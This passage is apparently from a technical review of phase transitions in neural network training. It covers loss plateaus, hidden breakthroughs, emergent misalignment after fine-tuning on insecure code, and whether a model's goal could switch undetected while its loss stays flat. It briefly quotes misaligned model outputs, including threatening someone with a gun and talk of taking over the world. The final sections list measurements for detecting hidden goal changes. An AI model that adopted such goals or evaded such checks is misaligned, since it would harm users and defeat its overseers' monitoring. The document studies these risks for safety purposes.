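These stages appeared in all five runs of each transformer, although the last stage of the language model varied. The boundaries are where a smoothed curve levels off, and their position depends on the amount of smoothing, so they are not evidence of a jump. The theory also has a gap, because the LLC is defined at a local minimum of the loss and a network midway through training is usually not at one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal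 workings of neural networks, that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it occurred.

### What a network learns during a plateau

The regression transformer reorganized itself after it had mostly learned its task, but other transformers make hidden progress before they can do the task at all. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied networks whose loss stays level for a long time before dropping suddenly. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers, copies the first one, and then gives the sum of each pair of neighbours modulo 17. For example, if the input begins 3, 15, 4, the output begins 3, 1, 2. They trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head on 256 newly drawn sequences at every step. Because the data are always new, training loss and held-out loss are nearly equal, so both stay flat during a plateau, unlike in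 grokking.

During the plateau, the network already copied the first number correctly but tended to repeat a single number for the rest of the output. Gopalani and Hu found similar partial solutions in other tasks. When adding numbers of up to four digits, for instance, the network first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1.

One measure of hidden progress is the share of attention that goes to the numbers each answer depends on. This share rose gradually over training, from almost zero to about 0.8, even though the loss dropped abruptly. Some of the rise happened between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely decreasing.

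Multiplying the useful attention weights by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, while multiplying them by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. Starting a new network with the attention and embedding weights of a trained one removed the plateau. Using trained weights for the fully connected layers instead did not help. These results are good evidence that the slow learning of attention keeps the loss high, at least in these small networks.

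The evidence from larger models is more limited. In the open Pythia language models, which have up to 2.8 billion weights, the internal activity at different positions pointed in nearly the same direction within a few training steps, as it does during the plateau of the small networks. In OLMo-2, which has 7 billion weights, the average similarity between positions fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These checks show that large models pass through a similar early state, but do not test whether attention improves before the loss falls.

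In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the intermediate results that a network needs to solve a problem. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching through a graph, and never showed a network the same example twice. In six of the tasks, the best held-out loss for a given amount of computation stayed level or fell slowly over a wide range of computation, then dropped quickly.

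Naidu and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular quantity from a network's internal activity. In binary addition, the probes could predict the carry for some positions before the loss fell. Naidu and colleagues call such quantities "quiet features" and those that appear while the loss is dropping "loud" ones.

In binary addition, a network can learn a useful feature without reducing its loss. Each digit of the answer depends on the carry and one digit from each number. If the network uses the carry and the first number's digit but not the second's, the answer digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the cross-entropy is ln 2, the same as for guessing. Learning the last of the three quantities removes all the uncertainty at once. This resembles the parity machine, where one wrong hidden unit reverses the output.

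To test whether the features matter, Naidu and colleagues removed them from the internal activity by shifting it to the point where the probe could no longer tell 0 from 1. They compared this with removing a random direction:

| Task and feature removed | Loss before removal | Loss after removal | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.031 | below 10⁻⁹ |
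| 16-bit addition, digit of the first number | below 10⁻⁹ | below 10⁻⁹ | below 10⁻⁹ |
| 32-bit addition, digit of the first number | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first graph search, queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

Naidu and colleagues conclude that individual quiet features are "causally necessary for task performance". This holds for most of the features they removed, but removing the feature for the first number's digit made no difference to performance in 16-bit addition and multiplication.

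The losses before removal also show that most of these networks had already mastered their task. The experiment therefore shows that a trained network uses the feature, but not that learning the feature during the plateau caused the later drop in loss. Many quiet features also again become harder to read once the loss has fallen, which further weakens the case for a causal link. The network may have switched to a different representation.

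Naidu and colleagues describe the networks as assembling these features step by step, and the probes succeeded for the early digits first. As in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, a gradual internal change comes before an abrupt fall in loss.

### Breakthroughs hidden in a smooth curve

A network's average loss can fall smoothly even if it learns each skill abruptly, provided it learns them at different times, as when hidden units specialize one by one. With 1,000 equally important skills, each jump would lower the loss by only a thousandth of the total. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding such jumps. POLCA first selects directions in weight space along which the loss has high curvature. For each token, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from the weights' movement along each direction.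 Finally, it groups tokens for which these contributions change at similar times.

They tested this on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Its average loss was nearly flat after about step 1,000. By their definition, 35.5% of the groups of tokens found with POLCA had a breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. POLCA also found a group in which 97% of the tokens required a carry, compared with 51% in the best group based on ordinary loss curves.

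In a second transformer, which had 40 million weights and was trained on Wikipedia, many groups corresponded to grammatical constructions. Movement along one direction reduced the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, while increasing it on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Such opposite changes partly cancel in the average loss.

Kangaslahti and colleagues regard these changes as abrupt, but their count does not establish this. They date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a moment, so the 35.5% reflects when the bends occurred and not how sharp they were. Some of the plotted contributions do change suddenly, but the full loss on the same tokens is much smoother because it also depends on movement along other directions. A sudden change in one contribution need not mean that the network's answers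 changed suddenly.

The method also requires many closely spaced checkpoints and expensive calculations of curvature, so they have applied it only to small models.

### Fine-tuning that changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on code with security holes. Afterwards, it also gave alarming answers, for example about harming people or taking over the world, to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that follows from training on a narrow set of bad examples.

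*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) defines emergent misalignment more strictly. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tune a second copy on secure code, and they count a model as emergently misaligned only if the copy trained on insecure code scores significantly worse. Their test has 240 unfinished sentences, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed this sentence by ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

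Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. Only the two largest instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both runs, and three others showed it in one. But the size at which the effect appears seems to depend on the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) produced it in a model with only 14 billion weights by training the model on bad financial advice.

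Misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the task, which matters to anyone who watches only task progress. Schreiber and Goldstein tested the open models throughout fine-tuning and looked for the last checkpoint without significant misalignment. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had by then acquired an average of 93% of their eventual skill at writing insecure code. Stopping there would have avoided the misalignment with little loss of that skill. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, this checkpoint came at step 8 of 40, so the misalignment was late relative to the skill but not to the length of training.

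A statistical test can exaggerate such a delay. Even if misalignment grew steadily from the first step, it would become statistically significant only once it stood out from the noise. But in one of the DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, the difference between the two copies stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

The 93% also measures task performance, not training loss. A model that already writes insecure code nearly every time can still become more confident in it, so its loss can keep falling. The GPT-4o result has the same limitation. Reducing the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment but kept 97.7% of the task performance. This shows that two models can have nearly the same task score and behave quite differently outside the task, but it does not show that they have the same loss.

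Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for different solutions to the same fine-tuning task by varying the course of learning. They found no strong case of a model that behaved better in general and had a similar or lower training loss, though they may have missed such solutions. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helps predict how it will score on them afterwards. The result of fine-tuning therefore depends partly on structure that the model already has.

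### Does the learned direction turn?

The strongest claim of a phase transition in emergent misalignment comes from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Edward Turner and colleagues. They left a model's original weights unchanged and trained a small addition to them, called a rank-1 adapter. The adapter is the product of two vectors, so one can follow the direction of the learned change throughout training. According to Rao and colleagues, Turner's team found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, together with a peak in the gradient norm (the steepness of the loss at the current weights) and a turn in the learned direction.

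A peak in the gradient norm is unexpected while the loss is on a plateau. With small steps of plain gradient descent, each step lowers the loss by about the learning rate times the square of the gradient norm, so the loss would fall faster during a peak. In practice, the relation is looser because gradients computed from small batches are noisy.

Rao and colleagues tried to reproduce these signs in Qwen2.5-14B. They used 6,000 questions about money, each with a harmful and a safe answer, and trained on the harmful answers, then the safe ones, then the harmful ones again. They tested both a rank-1 adapter and a larger one. To detect a turn at step t, they compared the directions from the weights at step t to those at steps t − 5 and t + 5. The cosine of the angle between these directions is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they turn back completely. They left out very small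 movements, which may be mostly noise.

The model became misaligned, but its gradient norm had no clear peak except a brief one at about step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious. The learned direction turned at step 200 in the first phase of training, but the turn did not match the change in behaviour and did not recur when they trained the model on harmful answers a second time. In the later phases, the direction oscillated whether the model's behaviour was improving or worsening.

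This counts against using a turn as a general warning sign, but it does not clearly refute the earlier result. The gradient norms come from the larger adapter, and Rao and colleagues compare the turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the larger one. They also do not report the training loss, so their experiment does not show whether behaviour changed while the loss was level.

Rao and colleagues also used the alternating phases to test for hysteresis, a memory of earlier training. The model's apparent hysteresis was largely an effect of answer length. Only 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and training on harmful answers again did not bring it back, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model a second time.

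Another 2025 study, by Arnold and Lörch, used order parameters to divide the overall change in a model's answers into parts. As Schreiber and Goldstein report, alignment made up only about 3% of this change and declined last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. A measure of overall change would thus mostly follow style and could peak before the model became misaligned.

### Sharp curves from gradual changes

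Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many improvements in language models appear sudden because of the metric used to measure them. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a network gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p¹⁰, which rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90% as p rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, although the network improves steadily on each digit.

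Measures of misalignment can have the same problem. Rao and colleagues had another language model score each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and counted coherent answers with a score below 30 as misaligned. If the scores of most answers drifted slowly from 50 to 10, the count would rise sharply as they passed 30. Schreiber and Goldstein avoid this problem by averaging the scores. They identify the same models as misaligned when they count bad answers instead.

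A sharp curve can also come from many gradual changes inside the network. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads slowly take on induction-like behaviour, and their mostly additive contributions together produce a sudden improvement. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 heads each contribute to the score of the right answer relative to a single wrong one, and each contribution rises steadily from −0.5 to +0.5 during training. The total rises from −50 to +50, and the probability of the right answer, 1/(1 + exp(−total)), goes from 10% to 90% within 4.4% of the training time. With ten heads, the same change takes 44% of the training time, so the curve becomes sharper as the number of heads grows.

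The main reply to the metric objection is that sudden changes also occur in measures without a threshold. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found them in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. One of these studies tracked the loss on a million held-out tokens in five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points across runs. The plateau experiments of Gopalani and Hu and of Naidu and colleagues also used cross-entropy, so a threshold cannot explain their sudden drops.

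This reply does not answer the objection about aggregation. In both plateau studies, the measured internal changes were gradual, and only their combination produced a sudden drop. An experiment on induction heads by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues also describe, provides better evidence of a specific internal cause. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention calculation so that an induction circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer transformers then acquired an in-context learning ability that they otherwise lacked, and deeper transformers showed the sudden improvement earlier. The improvement therefore depends on the induction circuit, but the experiment does not show that the circuit forms abruptly.

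None of these studies establishes a phase transition in the strict sense, which requires a limit of ever larger systems. Barez and colleagues explicitly use the term more broadly, for any qualitative shift, whether or not it is discontinuous. Approaching the strict sense would require a controlled series of sizes like the one Bi and colleagues used for modular addition, but with the network growing along with its task. Schreiber and Goldstein compared models of widely varying sizes, but the models also differed in architecture and earlier training, so they do not form such a series. Naidu and colleagues came closer by varying the length of the numbers in binary addition from 8 to 128 bits. As the numbers became longer, the drop in loss came after more computation, but the curve kept the same shape and did not become steeper.

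## When can a strategy switch leave the loss flat?

Most of the fine-tuning experiments do not report the training loss alongside the change in behaviour, so we cannot tell from them whether a language model's goal could switch while its loss stays level. The smaller models are easier to compare. In this table, "held-out loss" also includes held-out error and accuracy, and "outputs" are the answers to new inputs.

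| Case | Control parameter | What jumps | Training loss | Held-out loss | Outputs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary perceptron without noise | Examples per weight | Overlap with the teacher | Flat at zero | Error falls from 26% to 0 | Change | Proof of the formula, numerical threshold |
| Graph colouring at the clustering threshold | Average degree | Which colourings a sampler can reach | Flat at zero | Flat | Same statistics | Non-rigorous calculation, simulations |
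| Two-layer Erf network that specializes | Examples per weight, weight decay | Overlap with single teacher units | Generally jumps | Falls | Change | Replica calculation, small simulations |
| Two-layer Erf network with fixed weight length, whose units take on roles | Examples per weight | Overlap between students | Rises by about 3% | Flat | Change | Replica calculation for a metastable state |
| Attention layer | Sentences per weight, task mix | Positional and semantic overlaps | Minimized objective is continuous | Falls | Change | Non-rigorous calculation, runs started near each solution |
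| Modular addition at equilibrium | Noise, network width | Single neurons | Same as held-out loss, by assumption | Falls gradually | Change gradually | Approximate calculation |
| Modular addition during training | Training time | No internal jump found | Varies by 6–8% | Accuracy rises from 0 to over 90% | Change | 20 runs, theorems on constructed networks |
| Clock and pizza networks | Share of learned attention | Algorithm | Not compared | Perfect accuracy in both | Same answers, different confidence | Separate networks |
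| Small autoencoder | Number of examples | Pentagon to hexagon | Falls by about 0.02 | Falls slightly less | Change | Exact losses, posterior sampling |
| Fine-tuned language models | Fine-tuning steps | Disputed | Mostly unreported | Similar task scores | Change outside the task | Conflicting experiments |

Graph colouring is the only known case where both losses stay flat through an abrupt change, and in that case the student learns nothing about the teacher. Clock and pizza networks come closest to a hidden change of strategy, but no single network switched from one algorithm to the other.

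### What has to jump

The following rule is an original derivation from standard thermodynamics, not a result from the papers cited. Let θ be any control parameter, and write the Gibbs posterior as P₀(w) exp(−A(w))/Z, where A(w) contains every term that depends on θ. The total free energy, in units of the temperature, is F = −ln Z. Differentiating it gives

dF/dθ = average of ∂A/∂θ over the posterior

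Every control parameter therefore has a matching observable, ∂A/∂θ, whose average is the slope of the free energy. At a first-order transition, two branches of the free energy cross at different slopes, so the matching observable jumps. (Two curves can also cross with equal slopes, but this takes a coincidence, and the free energy then has no corner.)

For a new phase to take over as θ increases, its free energy has to fall relative to that of the old phase. The new phase's free energy therefore has a lower slope in θ, so the matching observable jumps down.

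| Parameter that increases | Term in A(w) | What jumps down |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature β | βE(w) | Total training loss |
| Weight decay λ | βλ\|w\|²/2 | Squared weight norm |
| Share ω of the data that comes from source 2 | n[(1−ω)L₁(w) + ωL₂(w)] | Loss on source 2 minus loss on source 1 |
| Number of examples n | Sum of the losses on n examples | Bayesian log loss on the next example |

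Pérez Ortiz and colleagues use the first row to obtain the training error of their two-layer networks by differentiating with respect to β. Chen and colleagues study only the last row, and mention transitions caused by changes to the prior or the true distribution as a separate class.

The rule explains why the binary perceptron's training error can stay at zero while the student jumps to the teacher's weights. The number of examples drives that transition, so the matching observable, which has to jump, is the loss on the next example. If temperature drives the transition instead, the training error has to jump.

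*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) illustrates the row for weight decay with an experiment on real images. Ersoy and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to recognize handwritten digits, then raised the weight decay in small steps and retrained after each. They found five pronounced transitions. At each, the weight norm fell abruptly, the error rose, and the network could no longer recognize particular digits. Networks that started from three different solutions gave indistinguishable curves.

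The error rises because the minimized objective is continuous at zero temperature, so when the penalty drops, the raw loss must rise by the same amount. Weight decay therefore cannot cause a switch that leaves the raw loss flat unless something besides loss and norm also helps determine which strategy is favored.

### Why more data cannot cause a fully hidden switch

For sample size, the slope of the free energy is a difference between whole numbers of examples. If the loss ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and β = 1, then

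F(n+1) − F(n) = −ln(average of exp(−ℓ) over the posterior after n examples)

where ℓ is the loss on the new example. The right-hand side is the log loss of a Bayesian student, who averages the predictions of all weight settings according to their posterior probability. Averaged over possible new examples, it is the student's held-out loss.

A phase can therefore overtake another only by predicting new examples better. It needs a total advantage of 2 ln 20, or about 6 nats, to go from odds of 20 to 1 against to 20 to 1 in favour, whatever the model or pair of phases. If the change in odds takes 300 examples, the average advantage is 0.02 nats per example. If it takes 3 million, the average is two millionths of a nat. A first-order switch driven by sample size alone therefore always shows up in the Bayesian held-out loss, but the effect can be too small to notice.

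The number of test examples needed to detect an advantage of two millionths of a nat depends on whether both versions of the network are tested on the same examples. Suppose the advantage comes from a difference of 2 nats on one example in a million. With the same examples, the difference reaches twice its standard error at about 4 million examples. With two different test sets, and a typical standard deviation of 1 nat between examples, reaching that threshold takes about 2 trillion examples in each set.

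The rule concerns the averaged prediction of all students, so a single student's held-out error can stay flat through a jump caused by more data. This happens in the first table when the units of an Erf student with fixed weight length take on roles, so that row only appears to break the rule. Before the jump, two students make partly independent errors, which averaging reduces. Afterwards they share more of their errors, so averaging helps less. If the outputs are Gaussian, the Bayesian log loss at β = 100 rises from about 0.76 to 0.77 nats. The rise suggests that the posterior is freezing into shared roles, somewhat as the colourings split into clusters, rather than moving to a better phase, which would lower the loss.

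The rule does not apply to clustering itself because the free energy has no kink at the clustering threshold. The Bayesian student's loss on each new edge is ln(5/4), or 0.22 nats, on both sides of that threshold.

### Conditions for an exactly level loss

If data fit does not distinguish two phases, something else must. Let Δ stand for the value in the new phase minus the value in the old one, and let S be the logarithm of the weight-space volume that a phase occupies. With weight decay, the two free energies are equal when

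βΔE + (βλ/2)Δ|w|² = ΔS

A loss-neutral switch has ΔE = 0, so the change in norm must balance the change in volume. Suppose, with invented numbers and β = 1, that the old phase has a log volume larger by 500 and a squared norm larger by 1,000. The old phase dominates when weight decay is weak, because its volume is larger, and the new phase dominates when weight decay is strong, because its weights are smaller. The two phases are equally probable at λ = 1, and raising λ from 0.994 to 1.006 changes the odds from 20 to 1 against the new phase to 20 to 1 in its favour. The average training loss stays the same, while the squared norm falls by 1,000.

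Volume is essential here. At zero temperature it has no effect, so if two solutions have equal loss, the one with the smaller norm is preferred at every positive λ, and changing λ could not reverse the order.

"Equal loss" must mean equal average loss under the posterior, which is stricter than having the same minimum loss. With β = 1, the average total training loss in a phase exceeds its minimum by roughly the LLC. If two phases have the same minimum but their LLCs differ by 100, their average losses over a billion examples differ by a ten-millionth of a nat per example. The loss is then flat for most purposes, but the difference is enough for sample size to drive a switch without breaking the rule.

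A switch can also stay hidden under less demanding conditions when the training data mixes several sources. Without noise or weight decay, the minimized loss on the whole mix is continuous at the transition, but the loss on each source need not be. If source 2 supplies 10% of the data and source 1 the rest, a switch could raise the loss on source 1 by 0.01 and lower the loss on source 2 by 0.09 without changing the average. With plentiful data, the average held-out loss would not change either. A developer who plots only the average would miss the switch, but separate curves for the two sources would show it clearly.

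SGD adds a further force, which depends on the learning rate η. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, calculated that training in finite steps on random batches resembles smooth descent on a modified loss:

loss + weight decay penalty + (η/4) × average squared gradient of a batch

This holds to first order in η. In this approximation, the squared gradient is the matching observable of the learning rate, so raising η can cause a switch to a solution with smaller gradients, and lowering it can reverse the switch. As evidence for the extra term, Ziyin and colleagues report that an image classifier's gradients grew when the learning rate dropped after 100 passes through the data. A second drop had little effect, which they attribute to the already very small learning rate.

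It is harder to predict which kind of solution a large learning rate selects. *Mind the Drift* (2026) describes two effects of large steps that can oppose each other in a simple class of linear networks. Depending on how these effects combine, a large learning rate can make solutions with few nonzero weights easier or harder to find.

### Drift among solutions with zero loss

Networks with more weights than they need usually have a continuous set of solutions with the same loss. If noise keeps changing the weights after a network has learned its task, the network can move through this set. Neuroscientists study this because of representational drift, in which the activity of individual brain cells changes over weeks even when an animal's surroundings and behaviour stay the same.

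Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained a network with one hidden layer to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. They used gradient descent with random noise added to each update. The loss fell quickly and then stayed level. Over a period that could be orders of magnitude longer than the initial fall, more and more hidden units stopped responding to any input, while the remaining ones became more specific to particular places.

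The effect appeared in nearly all of 1,151 simulations with various tasks, learning rules and kinds of noise. Plain gradient descent without noise produced no change after the loss had converged. The optimizers Adam and RMSprop produced the effect without added noise, perhaps because their rescaling of each step acts like noise near a solution.

Ratzon and colleagues explain the mechanism with a loss that depends on two weights, L = (xy)². The loss is zero everywhere along the x-axis, but the valley around the axis is narrower where x is large. Noise pushes the weights off the axis, and the slope that brings them back also moves them slightly towards smaller x. The weights therefore tend to move to where the valley is wider.

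This is an effect of the volume term of the free energy. At temperature T, the width of the valley is proportional to 1/x, so the network is ten times as likely to be in a short stretch of the axis near x = 1 as in an equal stretch near x = 10. Moving along the valley leaves the average loss at exactly T/2, because the weights stray further from the axis where the valley is wider. In a larger network, each steep direction adds about T/2 to the average loss, so the loss should fall slightly when a unit shuts down and some steep directions become flat.

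The type of noise determines where the network drifts. According to Ratzon and colleagues, noise in the updates reduces the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures, which is again the volume term, while noise in the labels reduces the sum of the curvatures. The modified loss of Ziyin and colleagues helps explain the effect of label noise. When the labels are exact and the squared error is zero on every example, all gradients vanish and the extra term has no effect. Random errors in the labels keep the gradients from vanishing, and these gradients are larger where the loss curves more steeply. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) described SGD with noisy labels reaching almost zero training error and then moving to a simpler solution on a much longer timescale.

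In most of the simulations by Ratzon and colleagues, the share of active units declined gradually during the drift. In some runs, units suddenly began to shut down after a long plateau. They compare this sudden change to phase transitions described elsewhere, but did not test whether it becomes sharper in larger networks.

Other studies mostly model drift as diffusion, a random walk of many small steps. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) shows that the random choice of training examples is enough to cause drift, with no measurable change in performance. *Stability through plasticity* models drift as diffusion in directions of weight space that do not affect the output, so the loss stays level by design. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* summarizes recent theories as describing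 reorganization over time with stable performance.

In other networks, the loss stays flat only because training continues. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* presents a calculation in which the hidden weights diffuse and the output weights keep adjusting to them. If the output weights are frozen while the hidden weights drift without a learning signal, performance deteriorates.

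Drift is therefore good evidence that a network can reorganize itself at constant loss, but not that it can do so suddenly. A sudden change is conceivable if a narrow passage connects two wide regions of zero-loss solutions. If the loss curves 100 times as steeply in the passage as in the wide regions along each of five directions, the passage is a tenth as wide in each, so its cross-section is 100,000 times smaller. The network could spend a long time in one region and then cross quickly to the other while its average loss stayed level. The plateaus that Ratzon and colleagues saw might reflect such a passage, but other kinds of slow dynamics might also explain them.

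It is unknown how common such passages are. Ersoy and colleagues moved digit classifiers from one good solution towards another, and the error varied along the way by only about a hundredth of its maximum. This shows that low-error paths exist, but not how wide they are.

### Late switches

The conditions so far assume equilibrium. A network in training, however, can stay trapped in a metastable state and switch late, which usually makes the switch easier to see.

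The autoencoder's free energy formula shows why. If two solutions differ in LLC by 100, and the one with lower loss first has the lower free energy at a billion examples, a switch at that point lowers the loss by two millionths of a nat. If the free energies instead cross at 100,000 examples but the network stays trapped until it has seen a billion, the loss drops by 0.012 nats, about 6,000 times as much. When the free energies cross only after many examples, the two losses must be nearly equal at the crossing, but a trapped network can remain in a solution whose loss is clearly higher.

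The invented example with weight decay is an exception. If the network stays in the old phase until λ = 1.5 instead of switching at λ = 1, the switch lowers the penalty by 750 but leaves the raw loss unchanged. A plot of the full objective would show a large drop that a plot of the raw loss would miss, though the raw loss would perhaps rise briefly as the network crosses a barrier.

Trapping also makes the result depend on history. Ersoy and colleagues note that the jump typically comes at a higher weight decay than the value where the two objectives are equal, depending on the learning rate, the optimizer and the starting weights. They only raise the weight decay. Lowering it again would test for hysteresis, since a trapped network should switch back at a lower value than the one at which it first jumped.

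The starting point can have the same effect. When Pérez Ortiz and colleagues started noisy training close to the teacher's weights, some networks had a lower held-out error than the Bayes-optimal student, which is impossible at equilibrium. The networks probably had not had time to leave their starting region. Two networks with the same data and settings can therefore keep different internal solutions throughout training.

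In finite networks, a sharper switch comes with a larger signal. The range of the control parameter over which the odds reverse, multiplied by the jump in the matching observable as it enters A(w), is about 6 nats. In the weight-decay example, the range is 0.012 and the jump is 500. If the squared norms differed by only 10, the jump would be 5 and the range 1.2, and the switch would be a gradual cross-over. A sharp switch therefore needs a large change in the matching observable, summed over all weights or examples, though the change per weight or example can be tiny.

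### Goals that agree on the training data

Suppose a model could pursue either of two goals, and both lead to the same outputs on every input the training distribution can produce. Both goals must then give the same training loss and the same held-out loss, so a switch between them can be hidden without the losses having to match by coincidence.

Such a switch is a first-order transition only if three further conditions hold. First, the two goals must correspond to separate regions of weight space. Second, some force other than data fit, such as volume, weight norm or training noise, must favour one goal, and another force must oppose it. Third, solutions that mix the goals must be worse than either pure solution or occupy less room. Otherwise the model could shift smoothly from one goal to the other, as the student in one variant of the attention model does when its teacher changes.

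More data can change which solution training favours, even if the added examples contain no evidence about the goal. If the solutions differ in LLC by 100, going from one billion to two billion examples shifts the log odds by 100 ln 2, or 69 nats, towards the simpler one. But the expected held-out loss changes by at most about a ten-millionth of a nat. This assumes that training follows the posterior, which is doubtful for SGD.

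If the goals disagree on a few training inputs, the data do provide evidence to tell them apart, though the average loss may not show it. Changing the data mix then has a direct effect, because it changes how often those inputs appear. Developers tend to keep weight decay constant, but they usually lower the learning rate during a run and often change the data mix towards the end. By the rule on matching observables, the gradient size and the loss on each source are therefore worth recording around those changes.

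Applying these calculations to the goals of large language models is extrapolation. Researchers know which overlap to measure in a teacher-student model, but they have no agreed order parameter for a large language model's goal, and they don't know whether different goals occupy separate regions of its weight space. The calculations show that a sudden change of goal that leaves the loss flat is consistent with statistical physics, but not how likely it is.

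### What could reveal a hidden switch

| Measurement | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | A switch caused by weight decay | A switch between solutions with similar norms |
| LLC | A change in how much room the solution has | A switch between equally complex solutions |
| Loss on each data source | Gains and losses that cancel in the average | Goals that agree on every source |
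| Overlaps between trained or sampled copies | Internal structure that copies begin or cease to share | A switch that no copy has made |
| Tests on inputs where the goals differ | The change in behaviour itself | Goals that the tester has not thought of |

The weight norm is the easiest to record, but it also changes for harmless reasons, such as when a classifier becomes more confident in answers it already gets right. A jump in the norm is a reason to look more closely, but it does not identify a new strategy. The LLC responds to volume, which the norm does not measure. But its estimates depend on the sampler's settings, and it can change gradually over a long stage of training, as it did in the transformer that learned linear regression.

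Overlaps between copies can be computed without knowing the right answer, and in two-layer networks they distinguish the symmetric state from the memorizing state. But the copies' hidden units must be matched up before they can be compared, and the method takes a lot of computing time. In the experiments of Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, with only 5,000 adjustable weights, a single run of gradient descent took up to 16 hours and sampling took up to 58. If every copy is trapped in the old phase, comparing them does not reveal that a better phase exists.

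The training loss must jump when temperature drives a first-order transition. Bi and colleagues therefore go too far in arguing that training loss and test accuracy can never serve as order parameters, on the grounds that they do not probe a network's internal geometry. For other control parameters, though, an internal measure may be the only one that changes. Such measures depend on how they are defined. Bi and colleagues based theirs on the top five directions of internal activity. Using three led to the same conclusion, but using ten weakened the result.

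Tests on inputs outside the training distribution come closest to addressing the question of goals. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that new inputs could separate two network states that perform identically on the original task. For example, if a model was trained only on red circles and blue squares, a red square would show whether it sorts by color or by shape. But the tester has to think of using a red square, and detecting a model that sorts by another feature, such as size, would require a different test.
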